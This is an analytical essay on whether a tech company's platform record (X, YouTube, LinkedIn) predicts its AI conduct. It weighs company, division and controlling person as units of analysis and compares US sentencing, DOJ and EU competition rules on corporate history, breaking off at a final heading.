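# Choosing the unit of analysis when linking tech companies' platform records to their AI conduct

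## What the inference is and which companies it concerns

Several companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) also run platforms where the public posts messages or videos. Google has YouTube and Microsoft has LinkedIn. Elon Musk controls both the social network X, formerly Twitter, and xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok. The platforms are older than the AI products, and people often judge the AI business by the platform's record. They usually argue that whoever failed with the platform will also fail with AI.

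A company's platform record is a reasonable place to start when judging its likely AI conduct. Outsiders see little of how a company trains and tests a model, but a platform leaves years of public evidence, such as rule changes, complaints, court cases and fines. However, the argument only works if the same party is responsible for both the platform record and the AI conduct, and a large corporate group contains more than one party that could be responsible.

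A critic of X's blue checkmark might say, "They weakened verification, so they will skimp on testing Grok." Twitter used to give the mark to accounts whose holders' identity it had confirmed, and the European Commission accepted that this scheme had been in line with industry standards. Under Musk, X began giving the mark to paying subscribers. The Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on the duties of online platforms, and the new checkmark was one of three grounds for the fine. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) reports the Commission's calculation that X's reviewers spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each application for the mark.

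"They" could be the company. In December 2026 that is SpaceX, Musk's rocket maker, which owns both X and xAI but bought them only in February 2026, long after X had changed the checkmark. "They" could also be the people who run X as a service. Their record includes the Twitter years, when verification met the industry's standards, but it is unclear whether they have any say in how Grok's developers test a model. Or "they" could be Musk. His record excludes the service's years before October 2022, when he bought Twitter, but includes his management of SpaceX and of the carmaker Tesla. The new checkmark is a departure from earlier practice if the record covers the service's whole history, but it is the usual practice if the record covers only Musk's time as owner.

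### The terms

The *unit of analysis* is the entity whose past conduct an observer counts and whose future conduct the observer predicts. It may be a company, a division or a person.

An entity's *platform record* is what it did in running a service that hosts or distributes users' content. The record includes good conduct as well as bad, so a list of fines and scandals is incomplete, and a company that has run a service for twenty years without much trouble also has a record. *AI conduct* is how an entity develops, tests, releases, monitors and corrects AI models and the products built on them. Most of it is routine, such as deciding how long to test a model before release or how quickly to fix a fault that users report.

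Some events involve both platform conduct and AI conduct. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (February 2026) described a company under growing regulatory scrutiny because its chatbot, Grok, had spread sexualised images. Building an image generator that produces such pictures is AI conduct, while letting them circulate on a social network is platform conduct. A critic who includes the episode in X's platform record and then cites it as proof that the record predicted xAI's behaviour has counted one event twice. A critic who cites it only as a reason to expect more trouble from Grok has a stronger argument, but is predicting AI conduct from earlier AI conduct rather than from the platform's record.

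SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its prospectus for investors, describes X as a distribution and data engine for the company's AI business. It also reports the monthly users of X and Grok as one combined figure. Both choices make it harder to draw a line between the platform and the AI business.

### Who draws the inference, and for what

The choice of unit depends partly on the decision it will inform. A legislator may want to know whether AI companies will keep voluntary promises or need a binding rule. Statutes bind whole classes of companies, so how firms of that kind behave matters more to the legislator than how one division behaves. A regulator with few inspectors faces the narrower question of which firm to examine first and to whom to address an order.

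Investors have little choice but to treat the company as the unit of analysis, because a share covers all of its businesses. Anyone who bought SpaceX stock for the rockets also bought a stake in X and Grok. Bloomberg Government described the business SpaceX had just taken over as short of revenue and billions of dollars in debt. Shareholders also accept Musk's control. According to SpaceX, he would hold about 82.4% of the votes after its 2026 share offering, enough to decide who sits on the board. Investors therefore have reason to study Musk as well as the company, even when they formally invest only in the company.

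Organisations that grade AI developers on safety face the choice of unit more openly. A rater can leave YouTube out when grading Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but has to decide how much YouTube should count when grading Alphabet, Google's parent company.

Another group is people who work at such companies or are thinking of joining one. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking the chief executive to reconsider. Alex Turner, who had spent more than two years on DeepMind's safety team, resigned over the deal. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, wrote that he felt "incredibly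 ashamed" to be associated with the lab.

Turner and Kirsch were judging a contract, so they had no need to discuss YouTube. But both treated a decision by Google as a fact about DeepMind, and a job candidate who worries about DeepMind because of YouTube makes the same inference. The inference is easy to defend for the contract, which concerned DeepMind's own models, but it needs more argument for YouTube's past.

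### Who owns and runs what

In December 2026 the ownership and reporting lines are these:

| Parent company | Who heads it | Platforms | AI developer | Who reports to whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, owner of Google | Sundar Pichai, chief executive of both | YouTube, part of Google | Google DeepMind, part of Google | Koray Kavukcuoglu heads Google DeepMind and reports to Pichai |
| Microsoft | Satya Nadella, chairman and chief executive | LinkedIn, Xbox, Bing | Microsoft AI, in-house; OpenAI, a separate company in which Microsoft holds shares | Mustafa Suleyman heads Microsoft AI and reports to Nadella; OpenAI's managers do not report to Microsoft |
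| SpaceX | Elon Musk, chief executive and chairman, with about 82% of the votes | X | xAI, renamed SpaceXAI and then SpaceXSI | The AI business and X both come under Musk as chief executive |

The Google row reflects a change announced in August 2026, when Pichai told staff in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, would take charge of Gemini model development, frontier research and the Gemini app. Demis Hassabis, who had co-founded DeepMind and led it as chief executive, became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and no one took over his title of chief executive.

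Accounts differ on how separate the laboratory remains. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California and that Google was partly absorbing the lab. A Google spokesperson denied the shift and said that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. The engineers spoke anonymously and some of their colleagues were upset, while the spokesperson had an obvious interest in calming things down, so neither account is enough to establish how much freedom the lab has from day to day. It is clear, though, that Kavukcuoglu reports to Pichai, who also heads the company that owns YouTube.

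Microsoft is a difficult case because it sells AI from more than one source. Fortune (2026) reports that Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and later also worked with the AI company Anthropic. Under an amended agreement that Microsoft has published, it remains a "major shareholder" in OpenAI and may use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, though no longer exclusively. OpenAI will also keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total.

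Microsoft also builds its own models. In Microsoft's *Announcing Copilot leadership update* (March 2026), Nadella and Suleyman announced changes to the teams behind the Copilot assistant and what the company calls its superintelligence effort. Suleyman, who had led the consumer version of Copilot, now concentrates on in-house models, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Reorgs Its AI Businesses*, which describes the change as a step towards doing without OpenAI's. For now, a prediction about "Microsoft's AI" may concern a model that another company trained.

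Microsoft's platforms are more scattered than Google's. LinkedIn hosts members' posts and Xbox carries players' messages. Bing is a borderline case because a search engine mostly points to pages that others host. The top leadership overlaps somewhat. Earlier in March, Microsoft (2026) had named Ryan Roslansky, who became LinkedIn's chief executive in 2020, among the executives who would report directly to Nadella.

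Musk's companies have changed names so often that the names can mislead. xAI bought X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. xAI took the name SpaceXAI in July 2026. Musk had earlier said that it would cease to be a separate company under SpaceX, according to Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). In October, after President Trump had ordered that AI be called "super intelligence", Musk said that the unit would become SpaceXSI. Constantin's *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order* (2026) reports this but gives no date for the change. By the end of that month, SpaceX was using the new name for a programme that recruits business partners for Grok, according to Kovar's *SpaceX Launches Grok AI Partner Program* (2026).

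The developer of Grok has stayed the same business through all of this, and xAI remains the most convenient name for it. X has also stayed in the group; Condon (2026) still listed it among SpaceX's operations in August. SpaceX places X, Grok and its AI data centres in one "AI segment" of its accounts, so anyone treating X and xAI as separate divisions has to find the boundary inside that segment. Google DeepMind and YouTube, by contrast, are distinct businesses within Google.

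Musk is also the clearest case of a *controlling person*, someone whose votes, ownership or office let them decide what a company does. He has all three, while Pichai and Nadella hold only the office.

### Who should answer, and whose conduct predicts

People who argue from a platform record often confuse the question of who should answer for past harm with the question of whose past conduct helps predict future conduct. Evidence that settles who should answer for the harm may be nearly useless for prediction.

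The Commission's decision on X concerned responsibility for harm. Fabbri lists its four addressees: X Internet Unlimited Company, X's main establishment in the EU; X Holdings Corp., which owned all of that company; X.AI Holdings Corp., which owned all of X Holdings; and Musk himself, as majority shareholder.

The Commission borrowed its reasoning from EU competition law. If one company wholly owns another, the Commission may presume that the owner exercises decisive influence over it, unless the owner proves otherwise, and may then treat the two as a single economic unit. This helps a regulator because a chain of holding companies doesn't protect the owner from the fine. The regulator also doesn't have to find out who in the group thought of selling the checkmark, or whether those people now work on Grok, but someone forecasting xAI's conduct does.

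The company that bears the cost of past conduct may not be the one whose managers were responsible for it. SpaceX was not one of the four parties, but it came to own the three companies that were when it bought X.AI Holdings, and its shareholders now bear the cost of whatever those companies pay. The purchase is not evidence of how careful SpaceX's own managers were in 2023, when X was refusing researchers' requests for data.

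A record can also be useful for prediction when nobody in the new setting is answerable for it. Nolan reports that Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of the Gemini project, left Google for OpenAI in June 2026. OpenAI is not answerable for Shazeer's decisions at Google, but a forecaster might still want to study them if Shazeer has similar authority in the new job.

A platform record can therefore help predict AI conduct only if the platform unit and the AI unit share something that could lead them to behave alike. This *link* may be people, decision rights, incentives, internal controls or resources. Pichai's authority over Google as a whole is a possible link between YouTube and Google DeepMind. Common ownership is limited evidence of a link, because an owner may collect the profits of two businesses and leave each to its own managers.

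SpaceX's accounts show that financial statements can be a poor guide to who ran a platform. SpaceX recast its statements for every period in the prospectus to include the earlier results of xAI and X, on the ground that the companies had been under common control. This lets investors compare revenue across years, but the figures include X's results from years when SpaceX did not own it. A reader could wrongly infer from them that SpaceX made X's decisions in those years.

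The two questions also call for different amounts of evidence. To establish a breach, the Commission needed to show what X had done with the checkmark, its advertisement archive and researchers' requests for data. It did not need to weigh these against everything X had done properly, or ask how many other platforms had done the same. A prediction needs both comparisons. If most large platforms have treated researchers badly, X's bad treatment of them is only weak evidence of how xAI will differ from other AI developers.

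The two questions come closest to having the same answer in Musk's case, because the control that makes him answerable for X also links him to xAI. But the Commission's case against him personally rested on his shareholding, which doesn't establish how much of Grok's testing and release he decides himself. A forecast about xAI based on his record at X depends on that.

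## Three places a record can belong: company, division or controlling person

An argument from a platform record to AI conduct relies on four premises. Below, U is the unit with the record, V is the AI developer, B is a way of behaving, and T is some lasting feature, such as a system of bonuses or a manager's dislike of delay.

1. U behaved in way B.
2. T, a lasting feature of U, caused that behaviour.
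3. T still exists.
4. V has T.

The conclusion is that V will tend to behave in way B.

*Successor Identity*, by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, imagines a bank, Fells Wargo, whose staff open large numbers of false accounts without customers' permission. When the bank finds out, it changes its brand, forces its chief executive to resign and sells its wealth-management division to another bank. To decide who should answer for the fraud, Diamantis would have a court identify the organisational feature that caused it and then ask who inherited that feature. Here the cause is a sales culture that pushed retail staff to open eight accounts for every customer. Rebranding doesn't change that culture, and removing one executive rarely would. The wealth-management division never had that culture, so the bank that bought it isn't responsible for the fraud.

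Diamantis designed this test for criminal punishment and expects other areas of law to need a different one. The test still suits forecasting, because it depends on what caused the behaviour and where that cause is now.

Premise 1 of the example leaves the unit open, since one can truthfully say that Fells Wargo opened false accounts, that its retail division did, or that its chief executive presided over the practice. The observer chooses the unit in premise 2, by saying whose lasting feature was the cause, and must then show in premise 4 that the AI developer has the same feature. People often switch features between the two premises. They explain a platform's failure by something particular to the platform, such as its dependence on advertising, and then expect the same failure from an AI laboratory because the two have the same owner. They may be right about both the cause and the ownership,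 but nobody has shown that the laboratory depends on advertising.

### Objections to each premise

The main problem with premise 1 is that the observer can choose how broadly to describe the behaviour. X sold its checkmark after very brief checks on applicants. A critic could call that charging for a badge, weakening identity checks, or being careless about safety. Only the last and broadest description also covers chatbot testing. It needs far more evidence because it describes a habit, and the checkmark was one decision.

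A defender of the company can answer premise 2 by saying that circumstances caused the behaviour. A platform that is short of money may sell whatever it can, and a different owner in the same position might have done the same. This reply is less convincing if the behaviour was repeated over many years and under different conditions. Wagner notes in *Criminal Corporate Character* that many companies accused of serious crimes had committed similar acts before, or even the same offence. Lasting causes would produce this pattern, but a large company in a hazardous industry also has many opportunities to offend. Even a lasting cause may be hard to identify. Diamantis admits that researchers are not certain which features of organisations cause crime, and treats culture and compliance programmes as the most promising hypotheses.

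Premise 3 is vulnerable because scandals lead companies to change. The worst episode in a record may have brought new managers, new rules and a regulator's supervision, making it less likely to recur than a minor fault that nobody noticed. However, a company's announcement of reform is weak evidence that it has fixed the cause. According to Diamantis, companies tend to adopt "paper programs", which are better at winning leniency from prosecutors than at detecting misconduct. Stronger evidence would be the company turning down something profitable that it used to accept.

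The objection to premise 4 is that AI development is different work, usually with different staff and customers. A video service that sells advertising earns more when people watch for longer, but a laboratory that sells businesses access to a model has no such reason to increase viewing time. If viewing targets caused the platform's failures, the laboratory may lack the cause, as the wealth-management division did.

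These doubts compound. Suppose premise 2 is 70% likely, premise 3 is 70% likely if premise 2 is true, and premise 4 is 70% likely if both are true. The chance that all three are true is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. In the remaining cases, the AI developer might still behave badly, but not for the reason the critic drew from the platform's record.

### What lasts in a company, a division or a person

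The company is the right unit if the conduct stems from its culture, incentives and controls, such as how it pays people, what targets it sets, how it treated earlier offenders and who checks the work. Diamantis (2019) argues in *Corporate Essence and Identity in Criminal Law* that a workplace with high quotas and little attention to legal limits can produce misconduct even among people not otherwise inclined to it.

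The philosopher Peter French distinguished two types of group, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* explains. An aggregate, such as a crowd at an accident, is a loose collection of individuals. A conglomerate, such as a corporation or a university, has procedures for making decisions and admitting members, and these preserve its identity as members come and go. This is French's answer to a sceptic who says that a company is only its people, so an observer should follow them instead. French's critics object that the difference is one of degree, which seems right. A forecaster can accept this, because the more a group's decisions follow from its procedures, the more its past conduct shows about what it will do with new members.

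Christian List and Philip Pettit take a position between French's and the sceptic's. As List summarises it in *Group agency and social ontology*, good social science often has to ascribe beliefs and aims to groups, although group agency has individualistic foundations. On this view, a researcher can legitimately say that a company values speed over testing, but should be able to point to something its people do, such as approving releases before the test results arrive. The claim does not require the company to be a person in any deep sense. Diamantis points out that organisations can influence how their members behave whether or not they are persons.

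Diamantis (2019), in *The Law's Missing Account of Corporate Character*, observes that people commonly call companies honest or deceitful, but that the law has no rules for identifying such traits, although it has rules for attributing acts and mental states to companies. Kim (2000) argues that a company can have a character of its own, and that courts should therefore not extend to companies the ban on using a person's character as evidence. Even if Kim is right that companies can have characters, an observer still has to show that a particular company has a particular trait and that its AI staff act on it.

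A division is the better unit if the cause lies in its own managers, its staff and the pressures of its product. Some divisions exist mainly on an organisation chart, and head office makes their decisions. The philosopher Carol Rovane (2014), replying to List and Pettit, argues that an agent's unity is never simply given. It comes from effort and will, and it can arise in a whole group, a single human life or part of one. This suggests distinguishing nominal divisions from those that act for themselves by treating a division as a unit to the extent that its managers have made it one, by setting their own priorities and keeping to them when the parent company wants something else. Courts and regulators use more formal tests of autonomy.

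If a record belongs to a controlling person, the lasting feature could be their temperament, their aims or their power to overrule others. Temperament and aims stay with the person from one company to another, but power depends on the votes and office they hold in each. Diamantis gives owners little weight as a cause of misconduct because shareholders are usually dispersed, struggle to coordinate and take no part in daily operations. Musk is not that kind of shareholder, since he both controls SpaceX and runs it.

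One way to decide between the three is to ask which replacement would have stopped the behaviour. If replacing the owner would have stopped it, even with the same staff and bonuses, the record belongs mostly to the old owner. Diamantis allows for this in rare cases, where a company can shed its criminal identity by firing one person. If the behaviour would have continued under a new owner but stopped with new targets for the division, the record belongs to the division. Sometimes any of several replacements would have worked, and then the record belongs to more than one unit.

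### Evidence for the five links

Once an observer has settled on a cause, premise 4 requires a link through which that cause could affect the AI developer. The table lists evidence for and against each of the five links.

| Link | Evidence that the platform and the AI developer share it | Evidence that they do not |
|---|---|---|
| People | Those who made the platform's decisions now make similar decisions about AI | Those people have left or do unrelated work |
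| Decision rights | One person or committee has approved, delayed or stopped releases in both | The AI developer's head has the final say and has refused the parent company's requests |
| Incentives | Bonuses and deadlines reward the same results in both, such as growth in users | The two earn money differently and pay staff for different results |
| Internal controls | The same legal, audit or safety staff review both, under the same rules | Each has its own reviewers, who can block a release |
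| Resources | The AI developer depends on the platform's data, money or users, and the platform's managers set conditions | The AI developer has other suppliers, or gets what it needs without conditions |

An organisation chart shows who may overrule whom, but not whether a chief executive who could stop any release has ever done so. Court testimony, internal emails and accounts by former staff are better evidence because they describe actual decisions. But they tend to concern disputes, so an outsider will hear more about chief executives stepping in than about them leaving a laboratory alone.

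Incentives raise a different difficulty because unconnected companies can share them. If every AI developer is under pressure to release models before its rivals, that pressure may well make a platform company careless about AI, but it will make the others careless too, so it is no reason to trust the platform company less than the rest.

Shared resources alone are the weakest link between a platform and an AI laboratory. A model trained on posts from X, for example, may pick up faults from them. That would be a good reason to examine the training data, but it would not show that the people who train Grok make decisions the way X's managers do. Funding alone is also weak evidence, because a laboratory funded by a platform's profits may be entirely free to choose how to spend them or may have to justify each project to the platform's managers.

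Links can also support opposite predictions. A manager who rushed products out at a platform may move to an AI laboratory where an independent team can block a release. The manager's move is a reason to expect haste at the laboratory too, but the difference in controls is a reason to doubt it. Which matters more depends on whether the manager can overrule the team.

### Why the whole can mislead about its parts

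The *ecological fallacy* is inferring the traits of a part from those of the whole. An observer who has figures only for a whole company may commit it by applying them to the company's AI division. Suppose two companies each launch 100 products and skip a planned safety review for 20 of them.

| | Platform launches that skipped the review | AI launches that skipped the review | All launches that skipped the review |
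|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 20 of 80 (25%) | 0 of 20 (0%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Company B | 4 of 80 (5%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |

Someone who knows only the company-wide rate of 20% will expect each company to skip the review for four of its next 20 AI launches. If each division keeps skipping reviews at its past rate, company A will skip none and company B will skip 16.

The reverse error is to infer a whole company's traits from one part of it. An observer who has seen only company B's platform, where staff skipped 5% of reviews, would think B careful, though it skipped exactly as many reviews overall as A. Arguments from platform records often combine the two errors by inferring the company's traits from its platform and then the AI division's traits from the company. In this example, someone reasoning this way would predict five skipped reviews in A's next 20 AI launches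 and one in B's, which ranks the two companies in the wrong order.

Another problem, besides averages, is that a whole can have a trait that none of its parts has. In *Corporate Identity*, Diamantis (2022) describes a ferry that capsized, killing nearly 200 people. The crew's conduct, taken together, was grossly negligent, but no individual's was, and the manslaughter charge against the company failed. Diamantis also describes the reverse, a personnel department in which one employee favours men and another favours women. The company hires equal numbers of each, although both employees discriminate.

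The ferry case is more relevant to AI. One team may test a model properly and another may test the app that contains it, while nobody tests how the two behave together. Good records for both teams would then be weak evidence about the product. Psychological research that Diamantis reviews suggests that people readily see hierarchical groups such as companies as single agents, which may make it hard to notice when a company differs from its parts.

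### When companies change

Companies also change over time, so an old record may no longer describe the unit that earned it. Suppose a company keeps its name but gradually replaces everyone who works there, as the crew of the ship of Theseus replaced its planks one by one. French's account implies that it stays the same company as long as its decision procedures survive. Diamantis reaches a similar result by looking at causes, arguing that newcomers adapt to the procedures, rules and culture they find, so gradual turnover seldom changes what an organisation does. The company's record then remains useful, but a division's record does not if its conduct depended on a few particular engineers who have since been replaced. Diamantis thinks replacing large groups at once is different, mainly because it makes other changes possible.

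People also intuitively give little weight to changes of staff when judging whether an institution is still the same one. Diamantis describes an experiment about a fictional school in Nazi Germany, in which participants were more likely to call it a different school if it switched from teaching Nazi ideology to ordinary subjects. A change of administrators alone had no such effect. This is evidence about how people think of identity, but it doesn't establish how much new administrators actually change a school, which a forecaster needs to know.

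Suppose the whole team behind a platform leaves for a rival and builds a chatbot there. If the team's habits caused its past conduct, its record is a guide to the chatbot. If the old employer's targets caused it, the record stays with the old employer and applies to whoever now works under those targets. Both may be partly true. This seems paradoxical if the record has to follow the group that is identical to the original, since two different groups can't both be identical to it. Some philosophers avoid the paradox by treating things as extended through time, so that two of them can share part of their history, and Diamantis borrows this idea for companies that split. A forecaster doesn't need it, because premise 4 requires only that the AI developer have the feature, not that it be the same entity as the one with the record.

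A founder who sells one company and starts another brings the same temperament and aims, but not the old company's procedures. The new company has few procedures at first, so the founder's record is probably most informative in the early years. It becomes less informative if investors gain the power to block the founder's decisions, or if the company grows too large for one person to keep track of. Meanwhile, the founder's habits may survive in the old company's rules and bonuses after the sale. Diamantis's doubt that replacing Fells Wargo's chief executive would change the bank applies here too.

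Mergers are the hardest case because the new company has two records. Under US criminal law, it inherits the liabilities of both firms, whatever else changes. Diamantis objects with the example of a small firm in which one employee has secretly committed a crime. A larger firm with excellent compliance buys it and applies its own controls to everything the small firm does. Diamantis thinks punishing the buyer makes little sense, and the small firm's record would also be a poor basis for predicting the merged firm's conduct. If the buyer had instead put the small firm's managers in charge of its AI work, their record would matter a great deal. The forecaster therefore has to find out whose managers, pay rules and reviewers the merged company kept. Diamantis leaves open how much reform makes a company a different one, but a forecaster can avoid drawing that line by giving the old record less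 weight as the changes take hold.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also develops AI models. Mark Zuckerberg co-founded Facebook, has always been its chief executive and controls a majority of the votes, so the company's platform record is also his. He has run no other large company, so the record alone cannot show whether the company or Zuckerberg explains its conduct. Internal documents could help if they showed which decisions he imposed on reluctant staff and which the staff made without him. The distinction would matter to a forecast about Meta's AI only if Zuckerberg left, because while he stays in charge, the company and the person lead to much the same prediction.

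## How prosecutors and regulators decide whose record counts

Judges and prosecutors often have to decide how much of a corporate group's past to hold against the part now in trouble. For example, a bank's brokerage may commit fraud eight years after the bank's mortgage business, run by different managers, was convicted of fraud. The United States and the European Union both have written rules for such cases, but their rules use different units of analysis.

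### The US Sentencing Guidelines

US federal courts use the Sentencing Guidelines to work out a convicted company's fine. Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025), the court starts from a base fine, normally the greatest of the gain from the offence, the loss it caused and a figure in a table. It then calculates a culpability score, which starts at 5 points for every company. For example, a large company can gain 5 more points if its senior managers took part in the offence, and a company with an effective compliance programme can lose 3. The score determines the multipliers that turn the base fine into a range. At 5 points, a base fine of $10 million gives a range of $10 million to $20 million.

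The court adds 2 points to the score if the company committed any part of the new offence less than five years after a criminal adjudication for similar misconduct, and 1 point if the gap was longer but under ten years. Civil or administrative adjudications have the same effect if they cover at least two separate instances of similar misconduct. Two extra points would raise the range in the example to between $14 million and $28 million.

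Past misconduct is similar to a later offense if the two are alike in nature, even if they broke different statutes. In the Commission's example, a Medicare fraud is similar to a later fraud of another type. A platform's past failure to remove illegal videos would probably not be similar to an AI developer's fraud on investors, so it would add no points even if one undivided company had done both.

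Under note 5 to the rule in the Guidelines, if a company consists of *separately managed lines of business*, the court counts only the history of the line involved in the current offence. Such a line is a part of a for-profit organisation that has its own management, its own books and a high degree of autonomy from higher managers. For example, a conviction at a group's video platform would not raise the score if the group's separately managed AI business later committed a similar offence.

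A division must meet all three conditions. One that keeps its own accounts but needs head office's approval for every launch would probably fail the test of autonomy. The Commission allows a looser unit for judging how widely managers tolerated an offence. There, a court may look at any "reasonably distinct operational component", which could be a single accounting department. The stricter definition makes sense for history, because a department that takes orders from above can't easily have a record of its own.

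Under Note 6, which covers changes of ownership, the court considers the conduct of the underlying economic entity, whatever its legal structure and whoever owns it. If two companies merge and continue as separately managed divisions, each division keeps its predecessor's history. A company that reorganises as a new legal entity also keeps its history. But a company that buys only another's physical assets, and not its ongoing business, does not acquire the seller's history. Excluding that history also makes sense when forecasting the buyer's conduct, because a buyer of servers and office buildings gets none of the seller's managers or procedures.

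Individuals' records matter later, when the court chooses a fine within the range. Under §8C2.8(a)(6), it should consider the criminal record of any senior person who took part in the current offence, condoned it or was wilfully ignorant of it. This excludes a chief executive who presided over repeated regulatory fines elsewhere but has no criminal record, and a director with a conviction who was not involved in the new offence in any of these ways.

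At the same stage, the court should consider any misconduct by the organisation that did not count towards the score. A platform's conviction that note 5 excluded from the calculation can therefore still be a reason to choose a fine near the top of the range. A federal court uses the division as its unit when calculating the range, then considers the company and its senior people when choosing a fine within it.

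The Commission also recognises that a company and its owner can be hard to tell apart. It describes most closely held organisations, those with relatively few owners, as "alter egos of their owner-managers". A court may reduce such a company's fine if it has already fined the owners for the same conduct. The reduction prevents double punishment and reflects the fact that in some firms the choice between company and person makes little difference.

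These rules are still current. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2026 Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines, Policy Statements, and Official Commentary* (2026) raised the table of base fines for inflation, effective 1 November 2026, and increased the highest entry from $150 million to $200 million. Resch's *U.S. Sentencing Commission* lists the subjects of all seven amendments, and organisations' prior history is not among them. Courts do not always apply the fine rules. Of 110 organisational cases in fiscal year 2025, the U.S. Sentencing Commission counts 36 in which the court applied them. In the rest, the court did not apply them or the data were missing.

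### The Justice Manual

Before any sentencing, prosecutors decide whether to charge a company, and they have their own guidance on how to treat its past. In October 2021 Lisa Monaco, then Deputy Attorney General, told them to consider a company's whole history of misconduct. According to *The Disclosure Calculus* (Andrews, Lew and colleagues, 2026), this covered the company's "parent, divisions, affiliates, subsidiaries, and other entities within the corporate family". One drawback of counting the whole family is that a group with 200 subsidiaries can accumulate more cases than a firm with one, even if each of its subsidiaries is better run.

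Monaco revised the approach eleven months later in the Department of Justice's *Further Revisions to Corporate Criminal Enforcement Policies* (2022). She kept the wide search but told prosecutors to give most weight to recent US criminal resolutions, which include settlements as well as convictions, and to misconduct involving the same personnel or management. Prosecutors should generally give less weight to criminal resolutions more than ten years older than the conduct under investigation, and to civil or regulatory ones more than five years older.

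The same approach now appears in section 9-28.600 of the Justice Manual, the Department of Justice's handbook for prosecutors, as part of the *Principles of Federal Prosecution Of Business Organizations*. Under this section, prosecutors should give less weight to cases involving remote entities in the corporate family, such as those without common management or shared compliance resources. They should also ask whether the old and new conduct had the same root cause.

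These tests closely match the links needed to argue from a company's platform record to its AI conduct. "Same personnel" is the link through people, "common management" is close to decision rights, and "shared compliance resources" are internal controls. Prosecutors could treat a shared bonus scheme as a root cause. They have no test for a group whose AI developer only uses the platform's data or money, and such use is also the weakest of the links.

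Under the Manual, corporate structure is "not dispositive", so prosecutors may consider past enforcement action against any division, subsidiary or affiliate if it is relevant. The Manual cites note 6 of the sentencing rule but not note 5, under which a court would leave a separately managed division's past out of another division's score. A prosecutor can therefore treat a platform's conviction as a reason to charge the group's AI business, even though a judge may later have to ignore that conviction when calculating the fine range.

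Prosecutors should give minimal weight to an acquired firm's misconduct before the acquisition if the buyer has effectively integrated the firm into a well-designed compliance programme and has remedied both the misconduct and its root causes. A buyer that leaves the old managers and controls in place has not met these conditions, and the acquisition alone does not reduce the weight of the firm's record.

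If a company works in a highly regulated industry, the department also asks prosecutors to consider whether its regulatory history is comparable to that of similar companies. For example, ten regulatory penalties may be ordinary for a large bank but alarming for a software firm.

### What changed in March 2026

On 10 March 2026 the Department of Justice issued its first enforcement policy for all corporate criminal cases except antitrust. It replaced the separate policies of the department's divisions and of US Attorneys' offices. Under the policy, prosecutors will decline to charge a company that reports its own misconduct, cooperates fully and puts things right, provided there are no aggravating circumstances. Recidivism is an aggravating circumstance, so the policy needed to define it.

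In May 2025 the Justice Department's Criminal Division adopted a narrow definition, which counted only criminal adjudications or resolutions from the previous five years for similar misconduct by the same entity. The 2026 policy widened it. Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Releases First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) explains that any criminal resolution in the last five years now counts, apparently whatever its subject, as does a resolution of any age for similar misconduct by the same company. Andrews and colleagues note that this is still narrower than the 2022 approach.

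It is less clear whose recent offences count. Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers a resolution that is under five years old or "otherwise based on similar misconduct by the entity". The words "by the entity" may apply to both parts of the definition or only to the part about similar misconduct. If they apply only to the second part, an AI developer could lose its guarantee because of a sister company's unrelated conviction. Prosecutors could still decline the case, because they may weigh the aggravating circumstances against the company's disclosure and cooperation.

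The policy left the Manual's weighting in place. Robins Kaplan, a law firm, describes the recent policies as preserving the Principles, and the Manual still contained the May 2024 text of section 9-28.600 in July 2026. Prosecutors therefore use a fairly short test to decide whether a self-reporting company qualifies for the guarantee, and the longer list of factors for the general decision on charges.

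### The undertaking in EU competition law

EU competition law applies its prohibitions to a larger unit, the *undertaking*, which the EU's Court of Justice defines as any entity engaged in an economic activity, regardless of its legal form. Several companies can together be one undertaking, or *single economic unit*, if one of them exercises decisive influence over the others. A parent has such influence when its subsidiary follows the parent's instructions in all material respects rather than deciding its own conduct on the market.

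A regulator would struggle to prove this from outside, so the Court lets the European Commission presume decisive influence. The Commission used this presumption in its decision against X, which X has challenged. In *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2009), a case about an animal-feed vitamin cartel, the Court confirmed that 100% ownership is enough to trigger the presumption. The Commission does not have to show that the parent ordered the cartel or knew of it. The parent can rebut the presumption with evidence that the subsidiary acted independently, but parents rarely succeed.

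Under its 2006 guidelines on fines, the European Commission may increase the basic amount of a fine by up to 100% for each earlier finding that the undertaking committed the same or a similar infringement. Because an undertaking may be a whole group of companies, one subsidiary's past infringements can raise the fine for what another subsidiary does.

The food company Danone challenged such an increase after the Commission fined it for a beer cartel in Belgium. The Commission had counted decisions from 1974 and 1984 about agreements among glass manufacturers, involving the same group when it was named BSN. The Court upheld the increase in *Groupe Danone v Commission* (2007). But under the US Guidelines, the glass decisions would have added nothing to the score if the glass and beer businesses had been separately managed.

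The Court has since set limits. In 2015, in a case about the Italian energy group Eni, it rejected an increase because the Commission had not explained well enough how Eni was involved in the earlier infringements. The parent must be able to contest the claim that it controlled the offending subsidiary at the time.

Another limit comes from *Sumal* (2021), in which a Spanish truck buyer sued a local Mercedes subsidiary for damages over a cartel after the Commission had sanctioned the parent for it. The Court observed that a conglomerate's parent may belong to several economic units, depending on the activity concerned. The buyer therefore had to show both common ownership and a link between the subsidiary's business and the cartel. On that reasoning, a video platform and an AI developer with the same parent might belong to different units, at least in claims for damages.

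### An order that binds a person at later companies

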